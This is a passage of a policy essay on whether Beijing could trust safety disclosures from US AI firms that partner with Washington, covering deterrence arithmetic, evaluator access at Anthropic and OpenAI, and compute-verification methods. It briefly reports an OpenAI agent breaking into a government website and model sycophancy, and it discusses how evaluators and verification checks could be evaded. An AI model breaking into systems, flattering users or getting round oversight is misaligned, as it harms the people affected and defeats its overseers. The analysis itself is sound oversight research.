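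Detection also deters a company only if somebody acts on it. If Washington punished only half of the lies it found, the expected penalty in the example would fall from 18 to 9, and the company would lie again. Washington would have to punish at least 56% of them to deter the company. CAISI's silence since June is a weakness here. Its testers may notice a false claim in a system card and get the company to correct it in private, but a foreign reader cannot know whether this ever happens.

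Partnership can even increase a company's incentive to lie. If an unwelcome disclosure would cost the company government business worth another 10, that raises the gain from lying to 20, and an expected penalty of 18 no longer deters it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic concerned contract terms rather than a safety report, but it gave every contractor a reason to consider such a loss when deciding what to disclose.

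### A lie that serves Washington

The deterrence argument depends on the U.S. government wanting to punish a firm that lies. It probably would want to punish a firm that lied to it, but American officials might welcome a lie told to Beijing, or might have asked for it.

Federal prosecutors answer to the president. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump dismissed the idea of new AI rules and posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice would therefore have to decide whether to charge an American company with misleading China. Whistleblowers can only partly get around the department. They can sue contractors on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *Polansky* (2023) that the department can take over such a case and have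 it dismissed. A company that deceived only foreigners also would not have cheated the U.S. government of any money.

The Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep accurate books, but 15 U.S.C. § 78m(b)(3) lifts that duty when a company cooperates with a federal agency on a national security matter under a written directive. The exception applies to accounting and doesn't permit a company to defraud investors or falsify a system card. A Chinese lawyer could still cite it as evidence that the U.S. government sometimes puts secrecy ahead of accurate records.

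In a much worse case, in 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and rigged its products so the agencies could read other governments' messages. The Washington Post's Greg Miller revealed the details in 2020. The company had sold equipment to more than 120 countries. China and the Soviet Union were protected because they suspected its ties to the West and never bought its machines.

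Europe's experience with personal data is a fairer test of ordinary regulation than Crypto AG, which was a covert operation. From 2000, American companies could bring Europeans' data to the United States if they promised to follow privacy principles called Safe Harbor. European officials could not check thousands of American companies, so they relied on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to punish any that broke their promises. The FTC brought dozens of cases, mostly against companies that falsely claimed to be taking part.

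The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement anyway in 2015, and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Its main concern was that American intelligence agencies could access the data and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge them. American enforcement may have made the companies more honest, but the FTC had no power over the NSA. A third arrangement took effect in 2023, after the Biden administration had limited some surveillance and set up a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The United States had to restrain its own agencies to regain the trust of governments that were mostly its NATO allies, and China has much more reason to doubt American restraint.

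### How sure would Beijing have to be?

A simple calculation with invented numbers can weigh the benefit of enforcement against the risk of official deception. Suppose an independent firm hides a dangerous result 20% of the time. A partnered firm hides it 5% of the time if its government punishes companies that deceive foreigners, but 90% of the time if its government wants the deception. If Beijing believes Washington would punish deception with probability x, it should expect the partnered firm to hide the result with probability 0.05x + 0.90(1 − x). This is less than 0.20 only if x is greater than 0.70/0.85, or about 82%.

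| Chance that Washington would punish the deception | How often the partnered firm hides danger | How often the independent firm hides danger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 20% |
| 70% | 30.5% | 20% |
| 82% | About 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 20% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% |

The threshold is high because Beijing has more to lose from partnership than to gain. Partnership cuts concealment by 15 percentage points at best and raises it by 70 at worst, so Beijing would have to think the good outcome almost five times as likely as the bad one before it preferred the partnered firm.

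The same formula gives different results for different governments, so a single partnership could make the same system card more credible in London and less credible in Beijing. American officials can be nearly certain that their government would punish a company for deceiving them, so they would expect partnership to cut the rate of concealment from 20% to about 5%. A close ally such as Britain might put x at 90% and also expect less concealment from the partnered firm. If Beijing put x at 50%, it would expect the partnered firm to hide danger more than twice as often as the independent one.

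The result also depends on how honest the independent firm is. If commercial pressure made it hide half of its dangerous results, the threshold would fall to 47%, and Beijing could prefer the partnered firm without trusting Washington very much. So if AI companies routinely mislead the public for profit, the case for partnership is stronger, even from Beijing's point of view.

Washington would have the strongest reason to keep quiet about a model that gave it a military advantage. So even if x averaged 90% across all models, it might be far lower for the few that worried Beijing most.

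### Where partnership helps

The right value of x also varies with the subject, because Washington's interests do. Government partnership probably improves the reliability of incident reports most. If a runaway agent had spread through networks in both countries, Washington would want Beijing to get accurate technical details quickly, and would be angry with a company for giving it false ones to pass on. Beijing could reasonably go above 82% for details it could check against its own records. It should be more careful about accepting that the incident was an accident, because Washington would also say that about an attack that had gone wrong.

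Washington has more reason to police some safety claims than others. The American and Chinese governments both want to stop terrorists from using AI to make pathogens. A false claim about safeguards against this would endanger Americans too, so Washington has its own reason to punish such a claim. It has less reason to correct a claim that a model used by the military is under firm control, because American officials would want Beijing to believe this whether or not it was true.

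Partnership is most needed for promises to respect a limit, since only a government can bind every company in the country to one. But a government that signed the limit could also exempt a secret project of its own. Without inspectors like the OPCW's, Beijing would have little reason to put x above 82%. Even with inspectors, the U.S. president's power to turn them away would lower the figure.

Partnership may, on balance, make a company's claims about its models' capabilities less credible to Beijing. American agencies have an interest in hiding what the strongest models can do in a cyberattack, and Executive Order 14409 gives them a classified benchmark for measuring it. A partnered company might describe its public products accurately but leave out its strongest model. Beijing would also find it hard to believe a company's claim that a model is weak, because a government hiding a strong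 model would want the same claim published.

When a company accuses China, Beijing worries that the company is inventing wrongdoing, not that it is hiding danger. The Justice Department seems very unlikely to prosecute an American company for wrongly blaming China, and Beijing would probably put the chance of punishment close to zero. Government partners can still add intelligence that the company lacks, which might persuade Japan or Australia that the accusation is true.

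### Who can punish the government?

Washington has more ways to hold a company to its word than a company has to hold Washington to its own. After signing with the Pentagon in February, OpenAI published answers to common questions. According to Duffy, on what it would do if the government broke the contract, OpenAI answered that "we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms" and added that it did not expect this to happen. Duffy gives OpenAI some credit for the technical limits it negotiated, but she points out that it can enforce the contract only by leaving; Anthropic had also assumed that it was free to leave.

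OpenAI would have to learn of a violation before it could end the contract over it, and OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that it may have only a limited view of how agencies use its models. Secrecy rules might then stop it from explaining why it had left, so a foreign government could see the contract end without learning what the Pentagon had done. OpenAI's public statement that its models will not direct autonomous weapons is partly a promise about the behavior of a customer it cannot control.

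Duffy sees American companies' distance from the state as part of a "trust premium" that the country earned by protecting due process and private-sector independence for decades. She wants Congress to stop officials from using laws aimed at foreign adversaries to punish American firms.

Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist who also writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that developers and the government should cooperate more and decide together, openly and consistently, when to restrict a model. He also wants federal benchmarks for AI security tools, so that customers can choose products based on performance claims they can verify. Public benchmarks would help foreign readers as well as American ones. The White House's August framework provides the cooperation Ferren wants, but it is secret.

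Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's first chief risk officer after the Snowden leaks and later served as President Biden's deputy national security adviser, makes a stronger case for partnership. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), she argues that Anthropic overreached when it asked for restrictions beyond what the law requires, because a company isn't accountable for protecting the country. But she thinks officials need the developers' knowledge. For example, models can be sycophantic, meaning they shift their answers to please the user, and a military planner who didn't know this could easily trust a model's advice too much. She therefore wants a permanent technical partnership between developers and the armed forces.

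Neuberger would make the security agencies disclose more, too. Her standard is whether an informed citizen who had read everything public about their work would think it respected the Constitution. That standard protects Americans, but a Chinese official could accept that the NSA met it and still expect the agency to use AI against China. She also tells companies and agencies that "We are all on the same side", which is close to what Beijing already suspects.

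Belfield's paper compares three ways to build advanced AI: private companies, a national project, and a partnership of American companies with the United States and its allies. He ranks the private route last for legitimacy, security and safety. He ranks the national project best for security but last for avoiding misuse, races and war, because other states might fear that its owner would use the technology against them. He prefers the allied partnership, which he ranks first in every category except security (second) and feasibility (last). These rankings are his own judgments, and he acknowledges that researchers have reached no consensus.

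If the largest training runs moved to one allied site, foreign governments would have one place to monitor instead of several. Belfield thinks an allied project could signal peaceful intentions better than a purely American one, but he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Chinese officials would therefore have to judge the site from outside, and they would still worry about secret work elsewhere. The main penalty in his wider plan, losing access to advanced chips, would hurt countries that import them but do little to restrain Washington, because the United States and its allies control the supply.

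On this evidence, Duffy's distance from government and Ferren's cooperation with it would each make disclosures more credible mainly to customers and allies. Distance would do little to persuade Beijing, because American law would still bind the company. Cooperation could do more, but only if the rules were published and someone outside the American government could see whether Washington applied them.

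### The incident channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a channel for official disclosures, but it still has no rules. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. On September 20, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reports, although officials from the two governments had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

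The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late on September 25. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still used the ordinary term the next day. The difference is trivial, but it is an early example of the two governments giving different accounts of what they had agreed.

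Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Afterward he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). American developers have a limited view of military use, so they could not vouch for such a promise.

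AI companies had asked for something like the channel. On September 23, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with a narrow agreement that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and a global alert system would follow. Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, but Beijing cannot check such statements.

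Amodei's order, with verification before alerts, is sensible because an alert is more useful to a government that can verify it. The two governments agreed on an alert channel first and have announced no way to verify alerts. Bessent made his proposal three days before the executives spoke, so their speeches did not prompt it, though the companies may have lobbied for it in private.

None of the official announcements gives companies a role in the channel, and their known contacts with the other side are informal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the May and September summits, but Nvidia sells chips and isn't a frontier developer in the sense used here. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October and briefed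 its staff. Such visits may help engineers understand each other, but they create no duty to disclose.

Chinese companies have been more cautious with official visitors. In July, several refused to meet advisers to the US Congress on a fact-finding trip, according to Razdan (2026) in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. The advisers arrived as the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Earlier that month, former American officials had said publicly that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese companies had good reason to see friendly questions about safety as intelligence gathering, and American companies could say the same about questions from Beijing.

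Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes. Washington can do this only if companies tell it about incidents quickly, and no federal law clearly requires developers to report every such incident. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. If an American model caused a serious incident in China, California officials could therefore be legally entitled to a report before the federal government knew about it.

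## Can outside evaluators or technical checks replace trust in the firm?

A foreign government would not have to decide how independent a company is if someone it trusted could check the company's disclosures. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for outside assessors to work inside their offices and publish their findings. Researchers have also proposed ways to monitor the computers that train AI models, so that governments would rely less on anyone's claims.

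### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. METR sees that material and publishes its conclusions. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators post inside large banks.

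OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR, as reported by 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
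|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and selected tests and records |
| Limits on access | No customer data or privileged legal advice, and model architecture only with special approval | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Funding | The two are discussing trials that METR would fund itself | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
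| Redaction | Only within set categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request removal of any non-public information |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can comment on the redactions | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI may not request a redaction merely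 because a finding is unfavorable, according to a passage from Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Some of these limits would matter a lot to a foreign defense ministry. A rival government can't test the models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce's full findings on them will go only to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's exclusion of customer data presumably covers whatever the NSA and other agencies do with its models. The evaluators may therefore learn very little about a company's work for the U.S. government, even if they learn a lot about how it trains and monitors its models.

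### METR's record so far

METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

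In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. According to 春夏冬, METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards, and doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

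METR also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public version contained no false statement, and outsiders could not have discovered the difference without METR.

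The same case also exposed a serious weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Chinese developers are among those it most wants to keep behind, so it has the strongest reason to withhold the evidence most likely to persuade Beijing.

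METR's staff spent eleven weeks on this assessment, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began in August under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so the assessment doesn't show how well the narrower October terms will work.

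In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR, where she works, wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Because of the redactions, Beijing has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

### Would Beijing consider METR independent?

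Some Americans doubt that outside evaluators are an effective check on AI firms. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. He quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

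Beijing would worry about METR's independence from the US government as well as from the companies. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, later worked for CAISI. No evidence has emerged that officials influence METR's findings. But METR is subject to the same American laws as Anthropic, so if an agency classified a test result, METR would be no freer than Anthropic to publish it.

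At least one Chinese state outlet has called OpenAI's four assessors independent. The brief, from the finance channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, appeared in 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估* and also described the assessors' access as deep. But it mostly restated OpenAI's announcement, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe.

Public funding could make evaluators less credible to Beijing. Anthropic cites bank examiners, who work for the state, as a model, and it wants evaluators to be paid eventually from a pooled fund or by governments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators. If Washington paid METR, METR would depend less on the companies, but Beijing would have a new reason to doubt it.

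Even an evaluator that Beijing only half trusts could help. In the earlier invented example, a firm with close state ties called 168 models safe, of which 70 were dangerous, so a model reported as safe had a 42% chance of being dangerous. Suppose an evaluator publicly objects to 80% of the false reports and none of the true ones. That leaves 112 unchallenged reports, of which 14 are false, so the chance of danger falls to 12.5%, lower than the 18% for an independent firm with no evaluator. If Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington controls the evaluator and would stop it from ever objecting, the chance of danger after an unchallenged report is 30%.

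If Beijing would relax only below 5%, as in another earlier example, neither figure is low enough. To reach that threshold, the evaluator would have to catch about 93% of the false reports, and Beijing would have to be sure that it did.

### How American intelligence used the inspectors in Iraq

Inspectors can serve a government without knowing it. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no aircraft or spies of its own. Governments lent it experts and kept paying them, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane.

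Iraq hid weapons and documents from the UN inspectors of UNSCOM, so in the mid-1990s the inspectors began listening to Iraqi radio traffic for signs of what was being moved. They needed help from foreign intelligence agencies to do this. In January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used the eavesdropping for its own purposes. Two months later, the Post's Barton Gellman reported that American technicians working on UNSCOM's remote cameras had hidden equipment in the system to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM had not known about the operation, and most of the intercepted communications had nothing to do with the banned weapons.

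For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and the accusation now turned out to be partly true. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British planes bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. A year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were on the UN payroll. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that UNMOVIC give them no information in return.

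Iraq's obstruction from the beginning and divisions in the Security Council also contributed to UNSCOM's collapse. UNSCOM was right about the weapons despite the spying, but that didn't get the inspectors back into Iraq. It had destroyed large quantities of weapons, and American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no significant stockpiles.

Iraq feared that the inspectors were spying on it, whereas Beijing would fear that American evaluators were covering for an American company. In both cases, though, the inspectors' honesty is not enough. UNSCOM's leaders could not vouch for equipment and staff that an interested government had supplied. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices and on its hardware. A company that wanted to deceive METR, with or without government encouragement, could keep a project out of the systems the team can see, and METR's report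 would be honest but incomplete.

### British, neutral and joint evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute has a record of finding weaknesses in American models, but it is part of the government of a close American ally. In February 2025, Britain announced that the institute would work with the defense ministry's science laboratory. Beijing could reasonably believe the institute's criticism of an American model but doubt its approval of one.

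An evaluator from Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland would have less reason to favor the US government. But neutrality is hard to verify, as customers of the CIA's Swiss encryption company discovered. An American developer would also have to give the evaluator access, and the US government could cut off that access at any time, as its June order against foreign users showed.

A joint team would not need an intermediary. There is a good precedent from the Cold War, when the superpowers disagreed over whether they could verify limits on nuclear tests. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Two years later, each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion with their own instruments, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk.

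Chinese and American scientists could similarly write their own questions and watch the same model answer them. The governments have agreed to share testing methods but have announced no joint team. Such tests would also reveal more than measuring an explosion, because scientists could measure its force without learning how to build the bomb, while anyone who thoroughly tests a model's hacking ability learns a lot about how to hack. A joint team might do better to start by testing something less useful to an attacker, such as how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

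### Monitoring computers and the people who run them

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for methods that would work even against a government determined to cheat. They interviewed 18 experts and concentrated on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide the task into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that:

1. The developer produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
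2. Those models have the required properties, such as a particular test score.
3. Known data centers did no undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a hidden data center.

They describe six ways to do this, which they call layers because each could in principle detect violations by itself. The table also shows which of the five kinds of disclosure each layer could help confirm.

| Method | What it could help confirm | Secrets at risk | Readiness in 2025 |
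|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Compliance with limits, and that a capability or safety score belongs to the declared model | Code, data and weights, if the chip has a hidden flaw | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | The same | Everything that passes between the chips | Needs development; some versions could fit existing chips |
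| Power sensors, plus re-running recorded work | Compliance with limits, and how the developer trained a model | Training data and code | Needs new sensors and secure computers for the analysis |
| Interviews with staff, which could accompany inspections | Incidents, safety practices and compliance with limits | Whatever the staff know | Simple and familiar, but of uncertain value |
| Whistleblower programs | Any claim a firm makes about itself, especially what it left out | Little, if the program is private and narrow | Ready to start, but of uncertain value |
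| States' own intelligence | All five kinds, including accusations | Whatever the spies can obtain | In use, but third parties can't easily check the results |

Features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They could record the programs a chip ran, and another computer would then analyze the record without revealing the details to anyone. But American companies design the leading chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China, and the company denied that there were any. Beijing is unlikely to trust a similar chip to report on an American laboratory. Separate devices are attractive partly because experts from both countries could examine them before anyone installed them.

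A developer could also prove how it trained a model by saving copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data it used in between. Inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random, rerun the training from the earlier copy and check whether this produces the later one. If the developer had falsified the records for 5% of the intervals, checking 20 intervals would give the inspectors a 64% chance of picking at least one of the false ones, and checking 60 would raise it to 95%.

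In practice the check is harder, because two runs of the same program on AI chips can produce slightly different numbers. Inspectors have to tolerate these small differences, which a cheater might exploit. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests that detect code and data designed to fool such a check.

Genuine records also don't rule out undeclared work in the same data center. To check for that, inspectors would estimate from power use how much computing the data center had done, then subtract what the declared projects needed. In a data center with 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide 5,000 of them, enough for a project of the size Baker and colleagues want to detect.

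Several methods together could be much stronger than any one alone. If six independent methods each caught half of all violations, only one in 64 would escape them all. But the methods are not completely independent. Interviews, whistleblowers and human spies all depend on somebody inside the project being willing to talk or unable to lie well, so a small and loyal team might defeat all three. Those are also the methods governments could use soonest. Baker and colleagues expect it to remain possible to circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

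Even perfect monitoring would leave important questions unanswered. It could prove that a model got a certain score, but not that a model with that score is safe. It would reveal little about whether an incident was an accident, and wouldn't show whether a company was right to blame Chinese hackers. It might also miss a military version of a public model. Retraining a model to refuse fewer requests takes far less computing than training the original, probably too little to be detected by a system built to find projects that use thousands of chips.

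Whistleblowers could reveal such a version, but American law would make that difficult. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to certain officials or inside the company. It doesn't protect an engineer who tells the Chinese embassy about a classified model, and that engineer could face a long prison sentence. The two governments would have to authorize a channel for such reports and agree on who could receive them, and neither has proposed one.

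That leaves each government's own spies and satellites, whose findings don't depend on a company's independence. Arms control has long relied on them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification, mainly satellites. Satellite images can reveal missile silos and large data centers, but they can't show what a data center is computing. China could learn more by hacking an American laboratory, though it could hardly show the results to anyone else. An American company that discovered the hack would also have another reason to disclose less.

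### What a company could do by itself

Companies have already tried disclosing when they withhold information. METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether the redactions affected the findings. It made similar statements in an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reports that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can use these statements to see whether evidence is missing and where.

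System cards could include a similar sentence about the government, such as "No agency has asked us to omit anything from this document". Readers would notice if the next card left it out. Apple tried this in 2013, when it said it had never received an order under one section of the Patriot Act. Later reports omitted the sentence, but new rules on reporting such orders had come out in the meantime, so readers could not be sure why. American law also limits such statements. Twitter sued for the right to publish the exact number of national security requests it received, and an appeals court ruled against it in 2023.

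OpenAI has voluntarily published only selected passages of its Pentagon contract. Transluce and Apollo have disclosed more of their agreements with OpenAI, including terms that weaken their own reports. A developer could be as open about its defense contracts by publishing every clause on secrecy, oversight and public statements, even if it had to withhold the technical details. Beijing couldn't rule out a secret clause, but a company that published a false account of its contract would risk a leak or a lawsuit.

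No frontier developer is known to have separated its defense work from its safety reporting in a way that outsiders could check. The Pentagon relies on a similar separation when a foreign company owns an American defense contractor. BAE Systems, a British company, does classified work for the United States through an American subsidiary with its own board and strict limits on what its parent can learn. An AI company could put its defense work in a subsidiary and bar that subsidiary's managers from seeing or editing safety reports before publication. This would reduce the pressure on the people who write system cards, but both parts of the company would still be subject to American law and would probably use the same models.

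No developer is known to have promised to notify foreign governments at the same time as its own government and with the same notice. OpenAI notified Australia, a US ally, 83 days after one of its agents broke into a government website. A company could write one notice for all affected governments and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Each government could then confirm that it had the same document as the others, but it couldn't rule out that Washington had also received a longer one.

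Such a promise would create political problems. In January 2018, after researchers found serious flaws in computer processors, The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the American government. Members of Congress demanded an explanation. The early warning was also a security risk, because the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws and used them before others had fixed them. An AI company would face the same objection if it gave Beijing early details of how its agent had broken into a network. It might have to send everyone a short notice immediately and hold back the technical details until the victims had repaired their systems. To be fair to Beijing, it would have to hold them back from the NSA too, which American officials would be unlikely to accept.
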